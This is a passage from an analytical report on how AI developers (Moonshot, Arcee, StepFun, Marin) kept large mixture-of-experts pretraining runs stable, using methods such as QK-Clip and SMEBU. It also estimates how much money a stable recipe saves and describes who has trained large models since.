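QK-norm, the obvious remedy, does not suit *Kimi K2* because the model's attention stores keys in compressed form. The software never builds the full keys when people use the model, so there is nothing to normalise. Capping the attention scores directly would not stop the underlying products from growing too large before the cap applies. The team therefore developed QK-Clip, which shrinks the parameters themselves.

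For each head, the software records the largest score S in the current batch. If S is above a limit τ, it computes

γ = τ / S

and multiplies the query weights W_q and the key weights W_k by √γ. The queries and keys are proportional to these weights, since q = xW_q and k = xW_k for an input x, so each of them shrinks by √γ as well. The largest score becomes

(√γ q) · (√γ k) / √d = γS = τ.

Suppose the limit is 100 and a head's largest score reaches 400. Then γ = 1/4 and √γ = 1/2. The software halves the head's query and key weights, and the score falls to ½ × ½ × 400 = 100. Every other score in that head also falls to a quarter of its value, so the head still ranks tokens in the same order but spreads its attention more evenly. If the largest score had been 90, the software would have left the weights unchanged because the score was below the limit.

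The real procedure differs from this in two details. First, the software measures S before Muon updates the weights but clips after the update, so the score returns to 100 only approximately, with an error from the effect of one small step. Second, each score in the model is the sum of a content part and a position part, and all the heads in a layer share the position keys. Rescaling those keys for one head would change the other heads' scores, so the team leaves the keys unchanged and multiplies that head's position queries by the full γ. Both parts of the score still shrink by the same factor.

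With τ at 100, 12.7% of the heads reached the limit at least once during the first 70,000 steps, about 30% of the run. After that, every head stayed below it, so QK-Clip had no further effect. To check for side effects, the team trained two small models, one with a much tighter limit of 30 and one without QK-Clip. Their loss curves were almost the same, and the team found no significant difference on later tests.

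There is good evidence that QK-Clip keeps attention scores down and does little harm. The evidence that it caused the smooth run is weaker, because nobody trained the full model without it. The team published a graph of attention scores rising in the trial with plain Muon, but no graph showing the loss becoming unstable.

StepFun had a different problem with Muon, which was that its runs occasionally had sharp loss spikes from which they did not recover. Restarting from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the spike, which suggested that the cause was rounding errors rather than the data or the model. Muon repeats a matrix calculation several times to compute each update, and StepFun used a fast version with six repetitions. The team had been running it in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a wide range of sizes but keeps few digits. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, the spikes did not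 return after the team moved only this calculation to float16, which keeps more digits over a narrower range.

A published setting can mislead someone who copies it without its context. The peak learning rate for Muon was 0.0002 in Moonshot's run and 0.0008 in Arcee's, but the two companies scale Muon's updates differently. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, Moonshot multiplies each update by 0.2√max(n, m). Arcee applies no such factor to square matrices, so at the same learning rate, Moonshot's step for a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix would be about 11 times as large as Arcee's.

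### Balancing the experts

A mixture of experts can also fail through expert collapse, in which most of its experts go unused. A component called the router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. An expert that receives few tokens learns little, so the router becomes less likely to choose it later.

The usual remedy adds a bias b_i to expert i's score when the router makes its choice, and adjusts that bias after every training step:

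b_i ← b_i + u · sign(n̄ − n_i).

Here n_i is the number of tokens that expert i received, n̄ is the average across experts, and u is a small fixed step. The update lowers an overloaded expert's bias by u and raises an underloaded expert's bias by u. Arcee used this method, with a minor addition, for Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini.

It did not work for Trinity Large. Sirovatka and colleagues report that in the first few runs, the loss fell as expected and the experts looked roughly balanced, but then the load became more and more uneven. The team tracked MaxVio, which is the busiest expert's load minus the average load, divided by the average load. A value of 1 means the busiest expert receives twice the average load. MaxVio stayed steady for a time, then climbed suddenly as experts collapsed, and both the loss and the test scores stopped improving.

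The team suspected the fixed step. An expert that is 1% over its share gets the same correction as one that is 200% over, so the biases keep overshooting and can never settle. The combined size of these corrections also grows with the number of experts. The replacement, called SMEBU (Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates), makes the correction depend on the size of the imbalance:

v_i = (n̄ − n_i) / n̄

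Δ_i = λ · tanh(κ v_i)

m_i ← β m_i + (1 − β) Δ_i

b_i ← b_i + m_i

The team set λ = 0.0005, κ = 2 and β = 0.5. tanh is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when it is large. An expert with three times its share has v = −2 and gets almost the full correction of −0.0005, while one 10% over its share gets about −0.0001 and one 1% over gets about −0.00001. The third line averages recent corrections to smooth out noise, and the software also shifts the corrections so that they add up to zero. The levelling-off seems to matter, because an earlier version without it balanced the experts quickly but became unstable later in training.

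SMEBU was only one of the changes that the team made. It had already lowered the learning rate, stopped applying weight decay (a steady shrinking of parameters) to the normalisation settings, and adjusted a constant that guards against division by very small numbers. Each change helped for a while, and then the experts collapsed again. With little time left, the team made six changes at once:

- It replaced the fixed-step method with SMEBU, which it had tested only briefly and at very small scale.
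- It went back from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in some calculations.
- It added z-loss.
- It added a small penalty for uneven use of experts within a single text sequence.
- It doubled the number of dense layers at the start of the model from three to six.
- It stopped tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same sequence.

After that, the experts stayed balanced and the loss fell smoothly. Sirovatka and colleagues write that they had no time for controlled trials to show which change was responsible. Z-loss cannot explain the stability early in the run, because a bug had set its weight to zero. The team switched it on later, when the largest logits kept growing. By then the planned weight of 0.0001 would have destabilised the model, so the team had to use one a hundred times smaller.

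### Watching the run

During the full run, engineers need to detect trouble before it shows in the loss. StepFun's cluster of 4,096 chips produced nearly six million measurements at every training step, and collecting them in the ordinary way would have roughly doubled the length of each step. The team sent them to a separate server instead, which reduced the delay to about a tenth of a second.

*Step 3.5 Flash* reports three instabilities that this monitoring helped the team find. One was Muon's rounding errors, and the other two occurred inside the experts. In the first of these two, some experts' outputs shrank towards zero and their parameters stopped changing, even though the router was sending them a normal share of tokens. A measure of load like Arcee's MaxVio would therefore not have detected the problem. The team attributes these "dead" experts partly to the lack of an explicit scale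 factor between the expert that works on every token and those that the router selects. It also blames rules that balance the load across experts within each small slice of a batch, because these can keep experts from specialising.

The remaining instability occurred in the model's deepest layers, where the outputs of one or two experts grew rapidly while those of the others stayed normal. The training loss hardly changed, but the ratio between the largest and the median expert output showed the problem clearly, and the team recommends monitoring it. The team attributes the growth partly to common two-token sequences, on which a single expert can specialise and then amplify its own output.

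With fixes for all three, StepFun's loss curve has a single brief spike over 17.2 trillion tokens.

Arcee's engineers also looked for sources of instability in how they fed text to the model. Their software cut long documents into pieces and put the pieces next to each other, so some parts of a batch contained too much of one subject. They built a buffer that draws pieces at random from thousands of open documents. In a small trial, it cut the gap between the highest loss in any part of a batch and the average loss by 46%. They added it to the main run before the last phase of training, and the gap fell by a factor of about four. The mix of text changed at the same point, so the buffer may not account for the whole drop.

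### What a reader can copy

These recipes give many details explicitly. The published algorithm for QK-Clip, including the Muon step, is 18 lines long. Moonshot gives its batch size (67 million tokens) and its full learning-rate schedule, which warms up over 500 steps, stays constant for 10 trillion tokens and then declines over 5.5 trillion. Arcee gives every constant in SMEBU and the starting values of its parameters. Both companies released their trained models, so anyone can check the design against the description. Marin posts its code, settings and predicted losses on GitHub.

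The data are much harder to copy. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* lists four kinds of text (web, code, mathematics and knowledge) but not their proportions. DatologyAI, a training-data company, prepared Arcee's text and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it synthetically. Sirovatka and colleagues give the size of each training phase and outline the methods, but not in enough detail for others to reproduce the mixture. Competition probably explains this gap more than any difficulty in documenting the data, since Marin publishes its data recipe. The missing information affects the finished model's quality more than the stability of the run.

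The accounts differ in how much they disclose about failed attempts. Arcee's engineers openly describe the collapsing experts, but their report may omit other failures. The abstract for AI Council's *Trinity*, a talk on the project, lists what broke when the team first ran Muon at scale as a topic, while the report's account of early trouble focuses on the router. Moonshot's engineers describe no abandoned full-size run, but readers cannot tell whether there was one. Failures are useful because they show which settings are close to causing problems, whereas a list of settings that worked does not show how far a newcomer can safely move away from them.

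Much of the work of operating a cluster is too specific to copy. Trinity Large was among the first large runs on Nvidia's B300 chips, which had recurring faults until firmware updates reduced them. Early versions of PyTorch, the software underlying the team's training code, did not fully support the chips, and later versions ran slowly on them, so the team tried successive daily releases until it found one that worked. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* reports similar trouble with B200 chips, which that group also received before the software was ready. StepFun relied on a training framework and a communication system built in-house.

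Marin's engineers had to write their own software for spreading experts across Nvidia chips because they found nothing fast enough for their tools. Such software limits how many tokens each expert can accept at once and may drop the rest. Huxiu reports that in earlier experiments, the share of dropped tokens rose from about 7% to about 40% when the team lengthened text sequences from roughly 4,000 to 65,000 tokens. The new software cut the share to about 3% at the shorter length, which is one reason the team began its run at that length. Others with the same chips and tools can use a written solution like this until those go out of date.

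Judgement about when to intervene is the hardest part to write down. Some decisions can be turned into rules. Arcee's system sends an alert if no training step finishes within three minutes. According to Huxiu, Marin has decided in advance that it may shorten the run and replan the rest if hardware trouble puts it behind during the first quarter of its tokens. Other decisions depend on how worried someone is. While training its first model, which has 8 billion parameters, Marin's team lowered the learning rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000 to check the model's progress. An engineer then worried that the loss on held-out text was not improving enough. Knowing what the team did next does not tell a reader how much improvement would have been enough.

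### Trinity as a test of whether a method transfers

Trinity's early failures are a fair test of whether a published method works unchanged in a new setting, under conditions about as favourable as possible. The formula for the fixed-step balancing method was public, and the same team had used the method successfully on two models with a similar design and the same optimiser. It failed on a third model that had twice as many experts, used half as many of them for each token and had about four times as many active parameters. Another laboratory with a different design and cluster should therefore expect some trouble of its own.

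StepFun used a balancing method of the same family as the fixed-step method through the main part of its run, with 288 experts, more than Trinity Large has. Trinity's trouble therefore doesn't show that the fixed-step method fails on all large models, and the number of experts cannot be the whole explanation. The trouble may have come from the method in combination with something else, such as the 8-bit arithmetic or the small number of active experts. The two reports don't provide enough information to tell whether a new model needs SMEBU.

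StepFun tried to stop the blow-up in its experts by clipping their weights, much as Moonshot's published QK-Clip method does, but this only delayed the problem. Directly limiting the values inside the experts worked. The comparison is imperfect because StepFun clipped the weights of a saved checkpoint, whereas Moonshot clips weights during training.

Published work still helped Arcee a great deal. Apart from SMEBU, the six changes were mostly known stabilisers. Sirovatka and colleagues credit the z-loss and the penalty for uneven use of experts to earlier reports from other developers, and they followed Marin's example when they had to switch on z-loss halfway through training. Once they knew that the experts were collapsing, the literature gave them a list of things to try, though not a set of instructions. To use that list, they needed instruments that showed the collapse, enough experience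 to connect the symptom with likely causes, and enough compute to continue after several failed starts.

This fits Dennis's view that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme without stopping it. It also suggests that a recipe is more useful to a team that has already trained a medium-sized model than to complete beginners.

### How much "zero loss spikes" proves

Moonshot and Arcee both say that their own runs had no loss spikes. The companies publish unsmoothed graphs of the loss at every step, which are good evidence that no large spike occurred over the part shown. Moonshot's graph omits the very beginning of training, and StepFun's omits the first steps and stops before the final reduction in the learning rate. The K2 Team gives a numerical rule for what counts as a spike, but none of these three reports does, so "zero" in one report and "one" in another may rest on different definitions.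 Marin's public records let outsiders follow a run in progress, but the run was only a few weeks old when Hall described it as going almost boringly well.

The claims also cover only the runs that finished. Trinity Large "completed training with zero loss spikes", but several earlier starts had failed. In those starts the loss flattened out instead of spiking, so a team that counted only spikes could have reported zero for them too. Developers whose largest runs fail altogether have little reason to publish a technical report, so the public record probably makes large-scale training look more stable than it is.

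A smooth loss curve is also weak evidence of a capable model. A developer can lower the loss by choosing text that is easier to predict. Kimi K2 and Trinity Large both finished without a reported spike, and Trinity trained on slightly more tokens. On AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, the released version of Kimi K2 scored 49.5% and the preview version of Trinity Large scored 24.4%. Trinity has only about two-fifths as many active parameters, and Arcee had time for only light training after pretraining. Conversely, the loss of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model was very spiky for about two-fifths of its training tokens, but Hall still judges that it turned out to be a pretty good model.

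## How much money and risk a stable recipe saves

A stable training recipe saves money mainly by lowering the chance that a run fails and the team has to start again. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this saving. The simple model below gives a sense of its size, but the model is original to this report and its failure rates are invented.

### The price of a failed attempt

Let C be the cost of one pretraining run that reaches the end without trouble, and p the probability that an attempt fails. A failed attempt uses up a fraction f of C before the team abandons it, and the team then starts again from nothing. If E is the expected cost of getting a finished model, then

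E = (1 − p)C + p(fC + E).

With probability 1 − p the attempt succeeds and costs C. With probability p the team loses fC and faces the same expected cost again. Solving for E gives

E = C(1 + f · p/(1 − p)).

Suppose failures come halfway through a run on average, so f = 0.5. If half of all attempts fail, the expected cost of a finished model, E, is 1.5C, where C is the cost of one complete run. If one in ten fails, E is about 1.06C. A recipe that lowered the failure rate from 50% to 10% would therefore cut the expected cost of a finished model by about 30%.

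The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a reduced version of the H100. That is $5.3 million at the report's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, and about 54 days on the company's 2,048 chips. For a project of this size, the lower failure rate would save about $2.4 million and 24 days on average.

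The DeepSeek figures look plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that training the model would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all its training phases.

In 2024, before *Kimi K2* appeared, DeepSeek also reported no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks in the whole run. So at least one team outside the richest companies already had a low failure rate without the later recipes.

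### One attempt or several

The expected cost applies to a developer that can keep trying until it succeeds. A small laboratory may have money for only one attempt, and its main worry is ending up with no model. With a single attempt, lowering p from 50% to 10% also lowers that risk from 50% to 10%.

Richer developers gain much less in this respect. With f = 0.5, each failure costs half of C, so a budget of 2C covers two failures and a complete third attempt.

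| Budget | Attempts it covers | Chance of no model if 50% of attempts fail | Chance of no model if 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 1.5C | 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 2C | 3 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 3C | 5 | 3.1% | 0.001% |

The laboratory with a budget of C gains 40 percentage points from the recipe, and the one with 3C gains about three.

Suppose a government will fund a project only if it has at least a 90% chance of producing a model. If half of attempts fail, the project needs a budget for four attempts, which is 2.5C. If one in ten fails, it needs only C. A recipe that lowers the failure rate from half to one in ten therefore cuts the required budget by 1.5C, more than three times the average saving of 0.44C. Only entrants that can raise C benefit from this saving.

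Arcee's budget for Trinity Large allowed one full run, which put it close to the position of the single-attempt laboratory. But it survived several failed starts, which suggests that those starts used much less than half of C.

### What drives these figures

The model treats every failure as a total loss, but teams often recover most of the work from a checkpoint. When they do, f should be the share of C that they lose, which can be much smaller than the share they have spent. If a run fails halfway and the team has to repeat only a tenth of the work done so far, f is 0.05, and the expected cost falls from 1.05C to about 1.01C. A stable recipe would then save too little to notice among a project's other costs. Marin's engineers kept 2.7 trillion tokens of training when they added QK-norm to their unstable model, and Meta finished training OPT-175B despite 35 restarts.

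Late failures, by contrast, increase the saving. If a fault appears only after 90% of the run and the earlier checkpoints already contain it, f is 0.9. Cutting the failure rate from 50% to 10% then lowers the expected cost from 1.9C to 1.1C, a factor of about 1.7. Time-bomb spikes would have this effect, but it is unclear how common they are.

The starting failure rate matters even more. Expected cost rises steeply as p approaches one because the formula contains p/(1 − p). With f at 0.5 again, cutting the failure rate from 80% to 20% lowers the expected cost from 3C to about 1.13C, while cutting it from 20% to 10% lowers the cost by only about 6%. A team that has trained several medium-sized models may already be near the lower end of this range. A beginner may be near the upper end, where a recipe could in principle save the most, but Trinity's early failures make it hard to say how far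 a beginner's failure rate would fall.

Developers seldom publish their failed runs, so the public record does not show the true failure rates. They are probably not close to zero, even for leading laboratories. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a newsletter article that draws on private conversations with people who run such laboratories, advises managers to expect failed runs and not to overreact to them.

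The model also assumes that attempts are independent, which is unlikely. A team that learns from a failure should be safer on its second attempt, but a team that doesn't understand the cause may repeat the mistake. A laboratory with a budget of 1.5C and a 50% chance of failing on its first attempt ends with nothing 25% of the time if its second attempt is equally risky. That figure falls to 10% if the team learns enough to cut the second failure rate to 20%, and rises to 40% if the rate is 80%. Extra money is therefore less useful to a team that cannot diagnose its failures, which makes a recipe that helps with diagnosis more valuable.

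Trial runs lower p, the failure rate, with little compute. Marin's ladder of trial runs used about 1% of the compute planned for its full run. With f at 0.5, the ladder saves as much compute as it uses if it lowers p from 10% to about 8%.

### The final run and the rest of the bill

The saving looks smaller next to a developer's other costs. DeepSeek put the full training of its model, including the phases after pretraining, at $5.576 million. According to its report, this covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which remove or change one part of a design to measure its effect. Many readers mistook the figure for the total cost of developing the model.

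Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has the best data on how much R&D compute spending can fall outside final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took the R&D compute spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), from documents the companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of the final runs behind the companies' released models by dividing each model's training compute by the effective speed of the chips and multiplying by a rental price. They compared both companies with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

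| | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final run | Saving of 0.44C as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $10 | 4% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $8 | 5% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $4 | 10% |

The last two columns are calculated from Denain and Wu's shares. On these figures, even a large drop in the failure rate would save only 4% to 10% of what the companies spend on computing power for research. Cottier assumed that GPT-3-era projects used about three times as much compute in total as in the final run. The ratios here are higher, but they cover a company's whole research programme and not just the work behind one model.

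These estimates have wide margins. Denain and Wu assumed that pretraining runs achieve between 15% and 35% of the chips' peak speed and that renting a chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute they had to guess. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models. The figures are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so the final runs' share of the actual computation is probably larger.

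Spending outside final training runs covers experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that a company trained but never released. It would also include any full-size run that the company abandoned, so a stable recipe would save some of this money. The published accounts do not show how much.

### How much experimentation a recipe replaces

If a public recipe made all of a follower's experiments unnecessary, the follower could develop a model for about a tenth to a quarter of what the companies in the table pay per model. This saving is an upper limit, and it is far larger than the saving from fewer failed runs.

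The only direct estimate of what documentation saves seems to be a remark by Interconnects that pushing the frontier takes "10x the resources" of repeating extensively documented work. The remark appears in an article about Tülu 3, a project by the research institute Ai2 to improve an existing model after pretraining. More than 20 people worked on the project and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, including hundreds from experimental runs. Interconnects estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach now that the team has published it.

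The remark is informal and concerns the choice of staff at least as much as compute. It also applies to a phase of training in which experiments take little compute. About 80% of the Tülu 3 experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and took less than a day each. A pretraining team cannot test its full run with experiments this small.

Rethink Priorities estimates that a full list of hyperparameters saves about 8% of the compute needed to replicate GPT-3, which suggests a much smaller benefit. The two figures measure different things, and the savings from published accounts of stable pretraining probably fall between them. These accounts explain much more than a list of settings, but most leave out the data. According to Interconnects, curating data probably took most of the Tülu 3 team's hours. A follower who copies an optimiser and a normalisation scheme still has to do that work.

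Repeating the original experiments would account for little of the cost of research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the basic design of nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 80,000 times as much, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of 6 × active parameters × tokens.

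Barnett's estimates leave out the cost of failed experiments and of later checks that an idea still works at large scale. A published recipe can spare followers these costs because it records which ideas worked at a scale they could not afford to test. DeepSeek itself benefited from such publications. Only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from the company, and he suspects that developers cite their own work too generously.

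A Portuguese-language project shows this on a small scale. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a pilot study on about 25 billion tokens that compared AdamW alone with a mixture of AdamW and Muon. The developers had read the published results on Muon, so they ran this one comparison instead of searching through many optimisers. The gradient norm was less volatile with the mixture (0.077, against 0.191), and they adopted it for their full training run. They still chose to check the published result on their own setup, and a larger project would have had to spend more on the same check.

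Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that knowledge from other laboratories has not removed the cost of experiments, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on them than on final runs. That spending does not show how much experiments would have cost without this knowledge, and a company that saves money by copying may spend it on testing new ideas. The periods in Denain and Wu's data also end by September 2025, before Arcee and StepFun described their runs and only a few months after Moonshot described its own.

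Denain and Wu look for these savings by comparing companies. Followers who can copy a recipe should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Distillation could also explain MiniMax's higher share, since Anthropic has accused the company of distilling its Claude models on a large scale, which would also reduce the research MiniMax needed to do.

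### Cheaper runs and safer runs

In the cost model, stability lowers p, while efficiency lowers C and therefore the cost of every attempt, whether or not it fails.

Changes in C can be much larger than the 1.4-fold saving from stability. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.788 million chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 with the 30.84 million used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 11 times as many hours on better chips for comparable or worse results. The paper credits DeepSeek's use of a mixture of experts, compressed attention and low-precision arithmetic. Some people have doubted DeepSeek's figures, and the two models differ in many ways, but no plausible change in the failure rate would produce a gap this large.

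The optimiser Muon is the clearest case of a published efficiency gain that also affects stability. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, which Moonshot published before *Kimi K2*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five dense models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. They tuned the settings for AdamW by a systematic search and used the same ones for Muon. Muon reached the same loss with about 52% of the compute AdamW needed.

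That figure probably does not hold for larger models. Liu and colleagues fitted curves in which loss falls as C⁻⁰·⁰⁵² for Muon and C⁻⁰·⁰⁵⁴ for AdamW, where C is the compute used. If both curves continue, the fraction of AdamW's compute that Muon needs grows by a factor of about 1.09 with every tenfold increase in scale. It would reach about 74% for DeepSeek-V3's run, which was about 10,000 times larger than their largest trial. This extrapolation is rough, because the two exponents are so close that rounding alone could change the gap between them considerably.

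Independent tests also found smaller gains. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned each optimiser separately and found that the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They attribute many claims of a twofold gain to poorly tuned baselines. In one widely copied setup, adjusting the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a saving of 10% to 15% in tokens for models of up to 4 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a follow-up, again found a gain of about 10% for Muon but 20% to 30% for a modified version, and the gap widened in longer runs.

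Muon may also be more valuable in large runs because it works well with large batches. Larger batches let more chips share each training step, so the run finishes sooner, but past a certain size the model learns less from each token. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, tested models of up to 72 billion parameters (8 billion active) at Nvidia. AdamW got worse at the largest batch sizes, while Muon and another optimiser, SOAP, stayed efficient at batches of up to 100 million tokens. SOAP had loss spikes, which the team removed by changing how often SOAP updates part of its calculation. An efficient optimiser can evidently still be unstable, and a team has to solve the two problems separately.

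Muon's extra work at each step can also cancel some of the saving. In *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026), Muon always beat AdamW on the same amount of data, but AdamW won on small language models given the same amount of time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Nvidia, using its own optimised software, measured a loss of only about 2% of the chips' useful speed on a model the size of Kimi K2. Moonshot and Nvidia have both released their code, so a newcomer can avoid most of this slowdown.

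Muon's gain may also disappear in later training phases. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon, and that larger models reach this point with fewer tokens per parameter. If this holds for models trained on 15 trillion tokens, Muon's lower pretraining loss would overstate its savings. Large developers still seem willing to use Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it.

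Muon can lose its cost advantage if it makes training less stable. Liu and colleagues saw no loss spikes in 5.7 trillion tokens, but early in the run the largest attention scores rose above 100 in some layers, higher than with AdamW. Attention scores grew far larger in the later trial that led Moonshot to develop QK-Clip. Suppose Muon lowers C by 12% but half of all attempts with it fail. The expected cost is then 0.88 × 1.5C, or 1.32C, compared with 1.06C for AdamW with a 10% failure rate. If a method such as QK-Clip brings Muon's failure rate down to 10% as well, its expected cost falls to 0.93C.

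If Moonshot's 52% figure is right, Muon is the better choice even when half of its attempts fail, with an expected cost of 0.78C. A laboratory with only C to spend could then make two attempts instead of one, which would cut its chance of ending without a trained model from 50% to 25% even if stability did not improve.

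## Who has trained large models since the recipes appeared

Two organisations with small staffs have pretrained models on more tokens than *Kimi K2* since Moonshot described its methods in 2025. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, and the Marin project finished a run on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026. Both have disclosed enough about their staff, chips and borrowed methods to show what a newcomer needs besides a published recipe.

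Thinking Machines Lab, founded by a former OpenAI executive, raised a hundred times Arcee's budget. Several governments have supported national teams. Meta had far more computing power than Arcee or Marin but never released the largest model it announced.

### Arcee

Mark McQuade founded Arcee in 2023 with Jacob Solawetz and Brian Benedict. According to Mint, they did not intend to build a model from scratch. McQuade had worked at Hugging Face, and before that he rose from field technician to cloud team lead at another company. He saw an opening when Meta seemed to turn away from its Llama models, which anyone could download. Arcee, which now has about 30 staff, began with a model of about 4.5 billion parameters.

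That number doesn't include everyone who worked on Trinity Large. Prime Intellect, a company that manages clusters of chips, ran the hardware. Seven of the 23 people named at the top of the technical report, including the first two, are its employees. DatologyAI prepared all the pretraining data. Arcee got much of the expertise it lacked from these companies, and a newcomer without such partners would need a larger team.

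Arcee AI's training run took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts the cost at roughly $20 million, about half of the venture capital the company had raised. Mint puts the total raised at $50 million, which would make the share 40%.

Chip time for the final run probably accounts for less than half of the $20 million. The run used about 1.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $8 million even at $5 an hour, well above the rates Denain and Wu assumed. The rest presumably went to the two smaller Trinity models, synthetic data, failed starts and salaries. If so, the whole project cost about two and a half times as much as its final run, close to the ratio Cottier assumed for GPT-3-era projects.

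Sirovatka and colleagues took most of Trinity's design from other developers. They used DeepSeek's layout of the experts and started from its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The attention design came from published papers. Their training code was a modified version of TorchTitan, a free toolkit, and their code for Muon came from a public repository. They also noticed that the Grok models released by Elon Musk's company xAI contain the same scaling factor for the first layer that Arcee had chosen. Developers can evidently learn settings from the files of open-weight models as well as from reports.

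Some of the borrowed methods failed. A published rule for splitting long numbers made the tokenizer hang for minutes on documents with long strings of digits, so the team had to rewrite the rule. Another method packed English text into about 29% fewer tokens, but the team could not reproduce the reported improvement in model quality and went back to a standard tokenizer.

Trinity-Large-Thinking, a later version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 96.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 24.4% for the preview version. Both came from the same pretraining run, so Arcee's work after pretraining probably explains nearly all of the 72-point difference.

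The Decoder compares the later version with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models when Arcee released that version. The Trinity scores come from Arcee's own description of the model.

| Test | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| PinchBench (tasks for AI agents) | 91.9 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 76.3 | 89.2 |

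Trinity nearly matched Opus on the agent test but got more than twice as many science questions wrong. Arcee presented the model mainly as a tool for agents, so the agent tests may also overstate its general ability. Mint concludes that Trinity trails models from Anthropic and OpenAI on many leading benchmarks, and that Chinese open-weight models still outperform American ones.

Arcee's biggest difficulty was raising money. Joe Floyd, an early investor who helped the company look for funds, told Mint that other investors repeatedly refused because Arcee's success would hurt their holdings in Anthropic or OpenAI. A shortage of computing time then cut post-training short. A better pretraining recipe would have prevented Arcee's failed starts and perhaps left more time for post-training, but it would not have persuaded the investors.

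### Marin

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024. Liang directs the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models and co-founded Together AI, a cloud company. Until mid-2025 the project had one full-time employee and used chips that Google donated. Its first model, with 8 billion parameters, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. Its next model, with 32 billion parameters, was unstable in training until the team added QK-norm.

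That rescue took more than a published method. When Liang posted the spiky loss curve, some readers told the team the run was doomed, but according to Marin's notes, people the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. The team had to decide whom to believe, and a newcomer elsewhere might lack such contacts. After QK-norm removed the spikes, the final phase of training went wrong for other reasons. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a stored set of mathematics texts was contaminated, and the way the team shuffled its data shifted the loss. The engineers fixed both faults and repeated the phase. The finished model outperformed Olmo 2 32B, previously the best model of its kind with fully public data and code.

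Hall concluded that one full-time person could not look after a large run. Marin joined Open Athena, a non-profit that tries to give academics access to frontier AI, and grew to ten full-time staff. The foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife then donated the computing power for a much larger model, and the project had to move all its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's.

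According to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), the team received 768 Nvidia GB200 chips on 15 July and wanted the best model it could finish by December. Each week the engineers asked whether another week of speeding up the software would give a better model by the deadline than starting training immediately.

Dial was most worried about problems nobody had thought of, so the team ran as many trials as it could on the new chips before the launch and looked through the plots by hand. One calculation went wrong about once in 10,000 steps, in one run out of ten, and made the measured size of the model's last layer collapse. One setting seemed harmless until the engineers raised one learning rate by 20%, after which the largest jumps in the gradient grew from about 6 to about 60 times the median. Both faults came from Marin's own combination of software and settings,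 so another laboratory's recipe would not have covered them.

Much of the design, by contrast, had already been published. Dial lists as "standard" several choices that Arcee had made for Trinity Large, including the ratio of local to global attention layers, the type of router and the rule for initializing parameters. Marin's model has 384 experts with eight active, as *Kimi K2* does. Marin may have taken these choices from Arcee and Moonshot or from the papers they read, but it did not have to discover them itself.

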